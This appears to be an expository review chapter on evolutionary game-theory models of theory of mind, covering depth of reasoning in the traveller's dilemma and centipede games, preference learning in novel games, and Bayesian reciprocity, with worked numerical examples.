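Other games do produce an arms race. In a class that Mohlin calls "Machiavellian games", the best response is always to be slightly more devious than the other player. He designed them with an observation by the primatologist Emil Menzel in mind. Belle, a subordinate chimpanzee, knew where food was hidden, and Rock, a dominant one, kept taking it from her. She began to sit on the food until he left, so he searched where she sat. She then stayed away from the food until he looked elsewhere, so he started to look away until she moved.

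The traveller's dilemma belongs to this class. Two travellers have lost identical suitcases, and each claims between 2 and 200 in compensation. The airline pays both the lower claim, but adds 2 for the traveller who made it and deducts 2 from the other. If the claims are equal, both get what they claimed. Level-1 players claim 196, the best response to a random claim, and level-2 players undercut them by claiming 195.

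| | Against level 1 | Against level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1 (claims 196)** | 196 | 193 |
| **Level 2 (claims 195)** | 197 | 195 |

Level 2 players earn more than level 1 players against either type, so they take over, and everyone then gets 195 instead of 196. Level 3 players then undercut level 2, and the undercutting continues until players claim the minimum of 2, which takes 195 steps of reasoning. Deeper reasoning can therefore spread even while it lowers the whole population's payoffs.

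This changes if players can tell how deeply others reason, as people who know each other often can. Mohlin assumes that a player recognises anyone below its own level, and that two players at the same level recognise each other and play the game's equilibrium. In this game both then claim 2, so two level-2 players now get only 2 each. A level-1 player who meets a level-2 player doesn't recognise its level and claims 196. The level-2 player claims 195, which still leaves the level-1 player with 193. Level-1 players therefore do well among level-2 players, and several levels can coexist even in this game. Players benefit from being recognised as simpler reasoners because a co-player who reasons more deeply has no reason to undercut them by more than a little.

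Much of the effect comes from the assumption that two sophisticated players who recognise each other choose the worst outcome available, which may seem odd. But Mohlin tried two other assumptions about such meetings and found broadly similar results.

Individuals in the model keep the same level in every game, so selection depends on their average payoff across all the games they play. Playing mainly coordination and hawk–dove games, with some Machiavellian ones, could plausibly produce the mixture of mostly low levels that experimenters find. But nobody knows what mixture of games our ancestors played, so the model can explain how the human pattern could have arisen but cannot predict it.

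### Players who learn about each other

Level-k players know nothing about their co-player's past behaviour, whereas animals and people usually know something about it. Theory of mind is largely a way to learn from what others do. *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) modelled players who learn about each other over many rounds. Devaine's later experiment with seven primate species used opponents that reason in much the same way.

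The zero-order player in this model has no theory of mind. It treats the opponent as a source of events with a certain probability, which may drift over time. Suppose it wants to predict whether its opponent will go left. It keeps an estimate $\mu$ of the log-odds of this, which corresponds to a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}.$$

After each round it corrects the estimate by a fraction of its prediction error:

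$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + w\,(a - p),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the opponent went left and 0 if not. The weight $w$ is larger when the player is less certain of its estimate, and remains larger if the player believes that opponents change quickly. Suppose the player starts at $\mu = 0$, which means a probability of 50 percent, and the weight is 0.4. If the opponent goes left, $\mu$ rises to 0.2 and the predicted probability to 55 percent. After a second left it is about 59 percent. The player then usually chooses whatever pays best given this prediction, with occasional random deviations.

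A first-order player assumes that its opponent is a zero-order learner and works out what the opponent has learned to expect from it. It uses the opponent's choices to estimate how quickly the opponent learns and how often the opponent deviates from its best option.

A second-order player is unsure whether it faces a zero-order or a first-order opponent. It keeps a model of each, calculates what each would do next, and gives more weight to the one that has better predicted the opponent's moves so far. Third-order players keep three such models and fourth-order players keep four. No player considers that its opponent might reason as deeply as it does.

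Devaine and colleagues simulated players of orders zero to four playing two games against each other in all 25 pairings, and repeated each simulation 500 times. In hide-and-seek, one player wins if both choose the same place and the other wins if they do not, so one's gain is always the other's loss. In battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one.

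In hide-and-seek, the deeper reasoner won whenever two players differed in depth. After 512 rounds, a first-order player predicted a zero-order opponent very well, while the zero-order player was almost always wrong about its opponent. But the gains became smaller as the gap in depth grew. A player that must consider many possible kinds of opponent learns less precisely about its actual opponent. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost, and it arises even though the model includes no penalty for thinking.

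This disadvantage was too small to stop selection from favouring deeper reasoning. When the researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics, zero-order players died out first, then first-order players and so on, until only the fourth order remained. A fifth order might well have won if the researchers had included it, so hide-and-seek alone does not explain why depth is limited. The fourth-order players also gained very little by taking over, because in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a population of identical players averages zero however well they play.

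Battle of the sexes gave a different result. Two zero-order players failed to coordinate, and so did two first-order players, whose predictions about each other were right only half of the time. Players of different orders coordinated well, and the best results went to first-order players whose partners reasoned more deeply than they did. Players of the second order or higher could coordinate with anyone, including players of their own order, and reasoning beyond the second order brought no further benefit.

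Two second-order players cooperated successfully because they held different false beliefs about each other. Neither can recognise that the other is also second-order. One typically came to believe that its partner was zero-order, and the other that its partner was first-order. They then behaved like a first-order and a second-order player, who complement each other.

In battle of the sexes, selection quickly eliminated the zero-order players and then, more slowly, those above the second order, leaving a stable mixture of first-order and second-order players. When the researchers combined the two games, the same mixture appeared once the share of cooperative encounters passed a threshold. This threshold was lower when players interacted for longer. Zero-order players survived only when players met for a single round and so had nothing to learn.

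Devaine and colleagues added two types of player without theory of mind to test whether theory of mind had done well only because it lacked serious competition. The first, a Nash player, always follows the game's equilibrium. In hide-and-seek that means choosing at random, which nobody can exploit but which never exploits anyone either. Nash players were not stable under any combination of games and durations, because the players with theory of mind did better among themselves. The second, a simple reinforcement learner, repeats whatever has paid off. It survived only in very short games, where deeper reasoners have little time to learn about their opponents.

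The reinforcement learner's failure is unsurprising because it closely resembles a zero-order player. In these games, the value of an option depends directly on how likely the opponent is to make a particular choice, so a player that learns the values of its options is in effect tracking the opponent's choices. Deeper reasoners often mistook the learner for a zero-order player and could exploit it in the same way. But this learner has no network and remembers only the values of its own options. Agents that can respond to the whole history of a game could learn far more from the same rewards, so the simple learner's extinction does not suggest that they would fail to model others.

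The model's main weakness is that all its players draw nearly the best possible conclusions from what they see, limited only by their assumptions about the opponent. Devaine and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that players would differ only in their depth of reasoning. But people make mistakes, and these could especially harm someone who reasons about what another person infers about them. Lenaerts and colleagues raise a similar objection and point to the many known biases in human decisions.

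The limit at the second order also depends on the model's only cooperative game, battle of the sexes, which rewards players for taking different roles, with one insisting and the other giving way. Second-order players can already coordinate on these roles, so a third-order player can't improve on them. Other cooperative games, such as the stag hunt, don't require players to divide roles in this way. According to Devaine and colleagues, players of every order would defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so any cooperation there would need an explanation other than deeper reasoning, such as the ability to tell whether the co-player is willing to reciprocate.

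The comparison with human data is also looser than it appears. Devaine and colleagues cite estimates that about 20 percent of people play at level 0, 33 percent at level 1 and 25 percent at level 2, and consider this consistent with a population of first-order and second-order players. But a level-1 player responds to an opponent without attributing any thoughts to it, so it is more like their zero-order player, the type that dies out in their model.

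### Errors and optimism in the centipede game

Lenaerts and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Their players learn nothing about each other, start from fixed and possibly wrong beliefs, and make mistakes when they reason. They play the centipede game, in which two players take turns to decide whether to take the larger part of a growing prize or leave it for the other. Taking ends the game. In the version with four turns, the prize starts at 0.5 and doubles every time someone passes, and whoever takes it gets 80 percent:

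| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes on turn 1** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Player 2 takes on turn 2** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Player 1 takes on turn 3** | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| **Player 2 takes on turn 4** | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **Nobody takes** | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Both players want the prize to grow, but each wants to be the one who takes it. A perfectly rational player reasons backwards from the end. On turn 4, player 2 would take, since 3.2 is more than 1.6. Player 1 should therefore take on turn 3, player 2 on turn 2, and player 1 on turn 1. The game ends immediately, and player 1 gets 0.4 and player 2 gets 0.1. People rarely take on turn 1, and most experimental games end between a third and two thirds of the way through.

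Each strategy in the model consists of two numbers. The first, $t$, is the earliest turn on which the player initially expects someone to take, where 5 means never. The second, $k$, is the number of steps the player reasons from that expectation. A player with $k = 0$ takes at the first opportunity from turn $t$ onwards. A player with $k$ of 1 or more believes that the other player has the same $t$ but reasons one step less.

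Suppose Alice plays first and has the strategy $t = 3$, $k = 2$. She initially plans to take on turn 3. In her first step of reasoning, she imagines that her co-player Bob expects this and would take on turn 2, because that gives him 0.8 and waiting for her would give him only 0.4. In her second step, she responds by moving her own plan to turn 1, where she gets 0.4 instead of the 0.2 that Bob would leave her.

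Now suppose each reasoning step has a probability $\varepsilon$ of going wrong, in which case the player arrives at a turn one too early or one too late, with equal probability. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.19, Alice has an 81 percent chance of correctly concluding that Bob will take from turn 2, and a 9.5 percent chance each of arriving at turn 1 or turn 3 instead. Her second step builds on whatever she concluded in the first, and can go wrong too. The chance that she makes no error in either step is 0.81 × 0.81, or about 66 percent. Turn 1 remains by far her most likely plan, but she may now plan to take from any turn up to the fourth.

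Such an error can help the player who makes it. If Alice mistakenly thinks that Bob will wait until turn 3, she will expect him to take on turn 4, because he only moves on even turns. She can then wait until turn 3 to take. If Bob happens to pass on turn 2, she gets 1.6, four times what she would have got by reasoning correctly.

Lenaerts and colleagues combined five values of $t$ with five values of $k$ to get 25 strategies, and let them evolve in a population of 500. Individuals tended to copy more successful ones and occasionally switched to a random strategy. The researchers adjusted the error rate and the strength of selection to match the behaviour of people in an earlier experiment, and the best fit had an error rate of about 0.19. Because they fitted these two parameters, the resemblance is weak evidence for the model. The distribution of depths and beliefs that evolved is more interesting,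 since they didn't fit it directly.

The most common depth was $k = 2$, and strategies with $k$ above 3 were the rarest. In a game with six turns and up to six steps of reasoning, two was again the most common depth, as the researchers report in a summary for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). No strategy was penalised for thinking, but adding a small penalty for each step made little difference to the players' beliefs.

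The successful players also tended to start from a high $t$, expecting others to let the prize grow for longer than anyone actually did. Under strong selection, one strategy, $t = 5$ with $k = 3$, resisted all others. Its users start by assuming that nobody will ever take, then reason their way back to taking about halfway through. Optimism and reasoning compensate for each other, because a player who acts directly on an optimistic belief waits too long and gets exploited, while one who reasons from a pessimistic belief takes at once.

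The patient strategy can beat taking on turn 1 because two players whose games end on turn 3 average 1 each over both roles, while two who always take immediately average 0.25. Patient players therefore do well once there are enough of them to meet each other, although a lone one among immediate takers does badly, like tit-for-tat among defectors. In contests between the two strategies, selection favoured the patient one only when the error rate was above 0.12. The immediate takers always won at error rates of 0.06 or lower, and were more likely to win between 0.06 and 0.12.

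When the prize did not grow, passing only changed how the players divided a fixed amount, so waiting could not make them better off on average. Players with low $t$ and no reasoning at all became the most common instead, and the optimism disappeared. The few remaining players who reasoned more deeply also started from low beliefs and took the prize as early as they could. So theory of mind evolved in this model only where players could gain by trusting each other a little.

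The model is too simple to include learning about a particular individual, which Devaine and colleagues consider the main purpose of theory of mind. A player can meet a thousand co-players who take early and still believe that the next one will wait. The players also assume that everyone shares their own initial belief. A real person who never revised their beliefs would probably lose to someone who learned from other players' behaviour.

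A bigger problem is that the result depends on exactly how the players reason. Lenaerts and colleagues tried three procedures. In the first, a player always plans to take one turn earlier than it expects the other to. In the second, it does so only if that gives it a higher payoff. The third adds inertia, so the player sticks with its earlier conclusion if taking earlier brings no gain. The results above come from the version with inertia, which they preferred because it fitted the human data best. With the other two, most players in the best fit had $k = 0$ or $k = 1$, and strong selection led everyone to take immediately. The main finding therefore holds only if people, or their ancestors, reason with something like this inertia.

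In a follow-up, *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) made different ways of reasoning compete. Some players erred only towards later turns, some only towards earlier turns, and some equally in both directions. Others always took immediately, or aimed for the largest prize without considering their co-player. Players who erred towards later turns did best, and Saponara and colleagues liken this bias to wishful thinking. Players who always took immediately never took over.

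The depth of reasoning remained limited here too, because each step passes on the errors of the previous one and can add its own. A chain of four steps is free of errors 43 percent of the time with an error rate of 0.19 per step, and 78 percent of the time with a rate of 0.06. Saponara and colleagues found that under strong selection, $k = 1$ took over at the higher rate, while $k = 2$ was most common at the lower one. At the higher rate and with weaker selection, players who didn't reason at all could also persist, making up about 40 percent of a stable mixture with optimistic one-step reasoners.

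The lower error rate comes from fitting this model to experiments by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, which Lenaerts and colleagues had also used to arrive at 0.19. Two similar models need very different error rates to reproduce people's behaviour in the same series of experiments, so the rate is not a measurement of how often people err. The difference between a peak at one step and a peak at two therefore may not mean much. The conclusion that errors penalise long chains of reasoning is safer, because it doesn't depend on a particular error rate.

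### Negotiation, and the time it takes

Each offer in a negotiation reveals something about what the person making it wants, whereas a player in the centipede game can only take or pass. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij simulated pairs of agents with different orders of theory of mind and found that it could help in competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive settings. In strategic games, each further order tended to add less than the one before, but second-order reasoning was particularly useful in negotiations, especially unpredictable ones. The researchers see this as support for Verbrugge's hypothesis that mixed-motive interactions drove the evolution of higher-order theory of mind.

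In *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population*, a graduation project supervised by de Weerd and Verbrugge, Berends (2024) tested whether the advantage in a single negotiation carries over to survival in a population. Zero-order, first-order and second-order agents moved around an environment and had to trade with each other to obtain the resources they needed. An agent that failed to collect enough died, and a copy of a randomly chosen agent took its place, occasionally with a different order of theory of mind.

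Agents with theory of mind benefited from it when they negotiated, but they eventually died out, leaving only zero-order agents, which lack it. Agents with theory of mind took significantly longer to reach an agreement, so they more often ran out of time to collect what they needed. For example, if a sophisticated negotiator gains 6 units from a deal that takes three rounds, and a simple one gains 4 units from a deal that takes one, the sophisticated negotiator collects only half as much per round.

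Berends found the same outcome in a version where agents remembered their partners, and so could refuse to negotiate with those who had proved incompatible and use what they had learned about the others. One might have expected memory to favour theory of mind, because knowledge about a partner is more valuable the more often an agent can use it.

Devaine and colleagues could not have found this effect, because all their players had the same number of rounds however they reasoned. Berends's result also depends on how the simulation replaces agents that die. Each replacement is a copy of a random survivor, so an agent with a large surplus is no more likely to be copied than one with barely enough. This favours agents that quickly secure enough to survive over those that bargain for more. Theory of mind might do better if richer agents were copied more often, or if agents could settle routine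 trades quickly and think harder only when a lot was at stake.

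## Why new situations favour inferring what others want

Fixed habits like those of Stahl's dumb players work only in games that recur. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, argue that theory of mind, or at least the part that concerns desires, has its clearest advantage where new games keep appearing. Someone who has learned what another person wants can use that knowledge in a game that is new to both of them, while someone who has only learned which action works in which game has to start again.

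Robalino and Robson illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. When two groups fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the call that warns of a leopard, and everyone scatters. The caller may understand that the others want to avoid leopards. Or it may once have given the call by accident while losing, and repeated it in later fights because the first one stopped. It would call in the next fight in either case, but only an understanding of what the others want would be useful to it outside fights.

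### Learning preferences or learning games

In the simplest version of the model, two players move in turn. Suppose Nora decides whether she and Sam go to the river or the woods, and Sam then decides what they gather there. The river offers fish or clams, worth 7 and 1 to Nora, and the woods offer berries or nuts, worth 5 and 4. Nora knows her own payoffs but not Sam's. If Sam prefers fish to clams, she should choose the river and get 7. If he prefers clams, she should choose the woods, where she gets at least 4.

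Each game places randomly drawn outcomes at the four end points of this decision tree, and occasionally a new outcome, such as honey, joins the pool. Two kinds of player compete for Nora's role. A naive player treats every combination of outcomes as a separate game, so it can use only its own payoffs the first time it plays one. Robalino and Robson generously let it play perfectly from the second time onwards. A preference learner remembers what players in Sam's role, who all share the same preferences, chose from each pair of outcomes. If it has seen them take fish over clams in one game and nuts over berries in another, it can solve the game above without having played it before.

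If Nora's and Sam's preferences are unrelated, even the best rule that uses only a player's own payoffs gets a quarter of new games wrong. When Nora's best and worst outcomes are on the same side, as they are here, each choice is right half the time. When her best and third-best outcomes are together, going to that side is right three quarters of the time. She can be certain only when her two best outcomes are together. These three arrangements are equally likely, so the error rate averages one quarter.

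### Why pairs are easier to learn than games

With 20 outcomes in the pool, a preference learner has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to learn. A naive player has to meet every way of filling a tree with four end points, and there are 20<sup>4</sup> = 160,000 of these if the same outcome can appear more than once.

An earlier working paper, Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014), *The Evolution of “Theory of Mind”*, describes the pace of novelty with a parameter $\alpha$. By the time the pool contains $N$ outcomes, the players have played about $N^{\alpha}$ games, so a high $\alpha$ means that new outcomes arrive slowly. With $\alpha = 3$, the numbers develop like this:

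| Outcomes | Games played so far | Pairs to learn | Possible games | Largest possible share of familiar games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 8,000 | 190 | 160,000 | 5% |
| **100** | 1 million | 4,950 | 100 million | 1% |
| **1,000** | 1 billion | 499,500 | 1 trillion | 0.1% |

The preference learner has about 42 games per pair at first, then about 200, then about 2,000, while the naive player falls further behind.

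The theorem generalises this to trees with $T$ end points. If $\alpha$ lies between 2 and $T$, the share of pairs that preference learners know approaches 100 percent, while the share of games that naive players have met before approaches zero. This is because the number of pairs grows like $N^2$ and the number of possible games like $N^T$, so $N^{\alpha}$ games are enough to cover the pairs but not the possible games. The harder part of the proof is showing that the right pairs come up. Robalino and Robson later defined $\alpha$ by the number of games between one new outcome and the next, which lowers it by one. Their range of 1 to 3 for the tree with four end points is the same condition as 2 to 4 in the working paper.

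Within this range, preference learners who respond correctly to what they have learned take over the population. Unlike the smart players in Stahl's model, they do so even if learning preferences lowers their payoff by a small fixed amount in every game. A naive player that happened to have the right response to every future game would still be unbeatable, but any particular set of responses fixed before the games appear will be wrong in a substantial share of them.

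Outside this range, the advantage can disappear. If new outcomes arrive too quickly, neither kind of player can keep up, and success depends on what each does when it doesn't know the answer. If they arrive too slowly, naive players become familiar with nearly every game and may do just as well without inferring what others want. Robalino and Robson link their result to the idea that human intelligence increased when our ancestors moved from the trees to the less familiar savannah. The link is only suggestive, since nobody knows how quickly new situations arose in either environment.

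The model also covers longer sequences of moves. With three players, the first has to learn what the second wants, but the second player's choice depends on what the third will do. A preference learner therefore first learns the last player's preferences, then interprets the second player's choices by assuming that the second player knows them too. Preference learners fall behind at the same pace of novelty however long the sequence is, but naive players at the start of a longer sequence must learn far more games.

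The model covers only desires. Everyone sees the same situation, so nobody has a false belief about it. Players also have no reason to hide what they want, because each is one of many in its role and meets new partners every time, so its choices hardly affect what others learn. If Nora and Sam met every day, Sam might take clams he didn't want to influence where Nora went next time. Learning preferences from choices would then be harder, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

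### People playing unfamiliar games

Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying “theory of mind”*, tested whether people learn preferences in this way. They recruited 174 participants at a Canadian university, made half of them first movers, and had them play 90 rounds with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. The games were built from seven outcomes, which can form 105 games if mirror images count as the same. Players saw their own payoffs, but only a question mark in place of their partner's. They knew that payoffs came in fixed pairs, so if 12 for one player came with 7 for the other, it always would. First movers could therefore recognise an outcome by their own payoff and gradually learn how much the second movers liked it.

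Many games didn't require this knowledge. In some, one option was better whatever the partner did, and first movers chose it 92 percent of the time. In others, first movers could find the right option by choosing the side with the higher average payoff, and they got 84 percent of these right. The experimenters removed the first type of game after 15 rounds and the second after 30. In the remaining 60 rounds, first movers were right 69 percent of the time when the two sides had equal averages, but only 48 percent of the time when the wrong side had the higher average. Their choices improved as the experiment went on.

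The 2014 working paper attributed this improvement to players learning others' preferences rather than learning the games. Playing the same game more often made no detectable difference, but seeing more choices between the relevant pairs of outcomes did. The 2017 analysis used stricter measures and found a less clear contrast. Having encountered a game before raised the chance of a correct choice by about 5 percentage points. In a new game, first movers did about 9 points better if their own earlier partners' choices had revealed the preferences they needed to know.

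Kimbrough and colleagues also looked for a more demanding kind of inference, in which a player who has seen others prefer fish to nuts and nuts to clams concludes that they prefer fish to clams, without having seen that choice. This makes learning much faster. In a simplified version of the model, doubling the number of outcomes multiplies the examples needed by about 16 for a naive player, by four for a player who learns each pair separately, and by only two for one who makes this inference. In the experiment, first movers did about 5 points better when they could solve an unfamiliar game this way, but the evidence was weak.

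The two analyses use the same data but differ on whose choices the first movers learned from. In the first, the choices of all second movers helped, and those of a player's own partners had no additional effect. In the second, only the partners' choices helped. Both support the conclusion that people apply what they have learned about others' preferences to unfamiliar games, but whose choices appear to help depends on how the researchers measured what each player had seen.

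The participants also filled in questionnaires about autistic traits, which the researchers used as a rough measure of theory of mind. In the 2014 analysis, those who reported fewer such traits learned others' preferences faster, with a correlation of −0.28 on the main questionnaire. In the 2017 analysis, the scores made no detectable difference to how well people used preferences they had seen directly. However, the opportunity to combine several choices raised success by 13 points among people with few autistic traits, but not among those with many. The scores also predicted who benefited from meeting the same game again. Remembering a game requires no theory of mind, so the questionnaires may reflect a more general difference in how people learn.

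### Inferring how much the other player cares

A preference learner knows nothing about honey until it has seen somebody choose or reject it. In 2020, Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, criticised Robalino and Robson's model for this, because people can often adapt to a completely new situation at once. The players in their own model can see everybody's payoffs but don't know how much their co-player cares about them. Each player tries to maximise

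$$u = v_{\text{self}} + \lambda \, v_{\text{other}},$$

where $v_{\text{self}}$ and $v_{\text{other}}$ are the two players' payoffs. A selfish player has $\lambda = 0$, one with $\lambda = 1$ values the other's payoff as much as its own, and a spiteful one with $\lambda = -1$ wants the other to lose.

Suppose Sam can choose between an action that he expects to give him 3 points and Nora 1, and another that he expects to give him 2 and her 4. He prefers the second if $2 + 4\lambda > 3 + \lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is above one third. If he chooses it, Nora learns that he cares about her at least that much. In the next game, he could give up 3 points so that she gains 3, but he doesn't, so his $\lambda$ is below 1. She can now predict his choice in many other games, including some with payoffs that neither of them has seen before. In the actual model, players sometimes make mistakes, so an agent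 with theory of mind assigns a probability to each possible $\lambda$ from −2 to 2 and updates these probabilities after every choice.

Qi and Vul held a tournament between seven agents. One played tit-for-tat. Three had a $\lambda$ of 0, 1 or −1 and no theory of mind, and assumed that their co-player chose at random. The other three had the same values of $\lambda$, but also inferred their co-player's. Every pair played 100 rounds, with new payoffs in each round. The researchers then simulated a population that began with equal shares of all seven, in which agents with higher payoffs became more common:

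| Games | Population at the end |
|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs** | Mostly tit-for-tat |
| **All symmetric two-by-two games** | About 70% selfish agents without theory of mind and 30% selfish agents with it |
| **All two-by-two games** | Mostly selfish agents with theory of mind |

Tit-for-tat does well in the varied prisoner's dilemmas because the same action is always the cooperative one. Across all two-by-two games, an action that helps the co-player in one round may harm it in the next, so copying the co-player's last action earns no more than choosing at random. Beating tit-for-tat in these games is therefore weak evidence for theory of mind, since any agent that looks at the payoffs could do it.

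Comparing the two kinds of selfish agent is more informative, because they differ only in whether they infer the co-player's $\lambda$. The agents with theory of mind assumed that everyone else lacked it, so they misjudged both each other and tit-for-tat. In symmetric games, they lost more from these mistakes than they gained from predicting simpler agents. They did better than the other selfish agents only when the two players' payoffs could differ in any way. Because the winners were selfish, the result also gives no reason to expect that agents who can infer motives will be kind.

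This tournament didn't include an agent that learns from rewards. *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, 2024) reports later simulations by Qi and Vul that added a reinforcement learner and varied whether the co-player and the payoffs stayed the same. Theory of mind had a unique advantage only when agents met the same co-player repeatedly while the payoffs kept changing. If the payoffs stayed the same, a reinforcement learner could learn by trial and error what worked against a particular co-player. If the co-player changed every round, an agent had no time to use what it had learned about each one.

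New games therefore favour theory of mind when the co-player is familiar. Robalino and Robson's model is consistent with this. Its players meet a stranger in every game, but everyone in a role has the same preferences, so the stranger's preferences are familiar.

In these simulations, an agent's best action often depends on what the other does at the same moment, which makes accurate predictions valuable. Many real-life favours don't have this dependence, so Qi also studied games in which each player can evaluate its own choice separately. Agents that inferred $\lambda$ and adjusted their own $\lambda$ in return did best. But a much simpler strategy that only distinguished cooperation from defection did almost as well, unless agents were uncertain about the payoffs their co-player perceived. For example, someone who lends you an umbrella may have a spare or may now have to walk home in the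 rain, and the favour reveals more about their motives in the second case. The Bayesian Reciprocator, a more recent model of cooperation, also infers motives in randomly generated games.

### A reinforcement learner that can generalise

The reinforcement learners in these models are much more limited than modern ones. Robalino and Robson's naive player cannot apply anything it learned in one game to another. Qi's reinforcement learner doesn't take the payoffs into account, so it cannot adjust when they change. Kimbrough and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out transfer between games is a crucial assumption, and cite experiments in which people do transfer what they learned.

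A neural network does so too, because it uses the same weights in every game. Suppose a network plays Nora's role, receiving the four outcomes as input and choosing a side. To play well in all 160,000 games, it needs only Nora's own payoffs and 20 numbers representing how much Sam wants each possible outcome, rather than 160,000 separate responses. Training could lead it to something like these numbers because they improve its choices in many games at once. If it also received information about what the outcomes had in common, such as that honey and berries are both sweet, it might even predict Sam's choice the first time honey appeared, which Robalino and Robson's preference learners cannot do. The theorem therefore shows only that learning each game separately loses to theory of mind, not that reinforcement learning in general does.

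A player needs information about others' preferences to do well in new games, however it acquires that information. When Nora chooses between the river, with fish or clams, and the woods, with berries or nuts, the river is right if Sam prefers fish and wrong if he prefers clams. A network that reliably chooses correctly in this game must therefore respond differently depending on what Sam prefers, even if nobody designed it to represent preferences. Robson had earlier made a similar argument that anyone who chooses correctly among a wide enough range of gambles must have, at least implicitly, a suitable measure of how much they value each result.

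This doesn't mean that the network attributes desires to Sam. It might have learned only that he takes fish when he can have fish or clams, a behaviour rule that works in many different games. The preference learners in the model might also have learned only rules of this kind. Robalino and Robson say explicitly that it doesn't matter what these players think, if they think at all, and that they could be "zombies" in the philosophical sense, with no inner experience. The model explains only why players benefit from acting as if others have preferences.

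The result still helps predict which training conditions might favour something like theory of mind. An agent that always plays the same game with the same co-player can rely on habits. If the games vary but the co-player doesn't, the agent can store that co-player's preferences in its weights, but it will then misjudge anyone who wants something else. An agent that trains with varied co-players has to infer each co-player's preferences from how that co-player behaves.

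Even then, a network may never learn to infer its co-player's preferences. The preference learners in the model try to infer them from the start, whereas a network has to learn from its rewards alone that doing so is worthwhile. When the players' preferences are unrelated, choosing the side with the higher average payoff is already right in three quarters of random new games. A network that has learned this rule can improve only in the remaining quarter, and only after learning a good deal about its co-player.

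## How reading motives affects cooperation and deception in evolving populations

In Qi and Vul's tournament, the players who did best by inferring others' motives were selfish. But someone who can tell what others care about can also use this knowledge to decide whom to help. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a player that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It cares about its own payoff, and it cares about another player's payoff to the extent that it believes the other player is of the same type. It maximises

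$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j \, B_{ij},$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is the payoff of player $j$, and $B_{ij}$ is its belief, between 0 and 1, that $j$ is a Bayesian Reciprocator too.

Suppose Bob can either pay 1 to give Alice 3 or keep his money. If he is a reciprocator, keeping is worth 0 to him and giving is worth $3B - 1$, where $B$ is how likely he thinks it is that Alice is also a reciprocator. He therefore gives when $B$ is above one third. For comparison, the model also includes two simpler types: selfish players, who value only their own payoff and always keep the money, and altruists, who value everyone's payoff as much as their own and always give.

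### Telling a selfish partner from a disappointed one

Nobody can see anybody else's type, so Bob has to infer Alice's from what she does. After each action he updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$B_{\text{new}}(\text{type}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{type}) \times B_{\text{old}}(\text{type}).$$

A reciprocator starts out believing that there is a 50 percent chance that a stranger is of its own type, and divides the rest equally among the other types. Players also make mistakes. Suppose they do the opposite of what they intend 2.5 percent of the time. Alice has the first move, and she keeps. As a reciprocator or an altruist she would have meant to give, so only a mistake could explain this:

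| Alice's type | Bob's belief before | Chance that this type keeps | Product | Bob's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 50% | 2.5% | 0.0125 | 4.8% |
| **Altruist** | 25% | 2.5% | 0.0063 | 2.4% |
| **Selfish** | 25% | 97.5% | 0.2438 | 92.9% |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the last column. Giving is now worth 3 × 0.048 − 1 = −0.86 to Bob, so he keeps too.

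Suppose that Bob moved first and kept by mistake, and that Alice then kept. A reciprocator in her position would think Bob was probably selfish and would therefore intend to keep. Bob can work this out, so his belief that she is a reciprocator rises to 66 percent, and he gives next time. His gift brings Alice's belief about him back to exactly 50 percent, and she gives as well. Each player misses out on one gift because of the mistake, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have gone on retaliating.

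To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob needs to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Devaine and colleagues ended this regress by having each player assume that its opponent reasons less deeply, so their players could never recognise an equal. That assumption would not work for reciprocators, which need to recognise their own kind. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead have each player work out what an outside observer would believe after seeing only the events that both players saw. Bob assumes that Alice's opinion of him matches the observer's, and Alice assumes the same about Bob's opinion of her. Because both saw the same events, they reach the same answers without having to reason through further levels of belief.

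The shortcut requires a separate set of beliefs for every group of players who have seen the same events. If all interactions are private, or all are public, the number of sets grows in proportion to the population. If some are private and some public, it can reach 2<sup>N</sup> for N players, or 1,024 for ten. The shortcut also limits which false beliefs a player can understand. Bob can account for Alice missing an event, but not for her misperceiving it.

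### Cooperation when no two games are alike

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested the reciprocator in a "Game Generator", which generates a new decision each time. One player can do nothing or choose among randomly drawn ways of helping another player. Helping may lower the helper's own payoff, but the receiver always gains more than the helper loses. The actions have no labels such as "cooperate", so a strategy like tit-for-tat needs an extra rule for classifying them before it can be used.

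Reciprocators, altruists and selfish players evolved in a population of ten under a version of the Moran process in which individuals occasionally switch to a random type. Selfish players were the most common type when each pair played one or two rounds, but reciprocators were the most common when pairs played three or more.

A simpler game shows why the number of rounds matters. In every round, both players decide whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3, and neither makes mistakes. Two reciprocators then earn 2 points each per round. A selfish player gets 3 points from a reciprocator in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the reciprocator loses 1. In a large population, reciprocators do better than selfish players over two rounds only if they make up more than half of it. Over three rounds they need more than a quarter, and over nine rounds more than one sixteenth.

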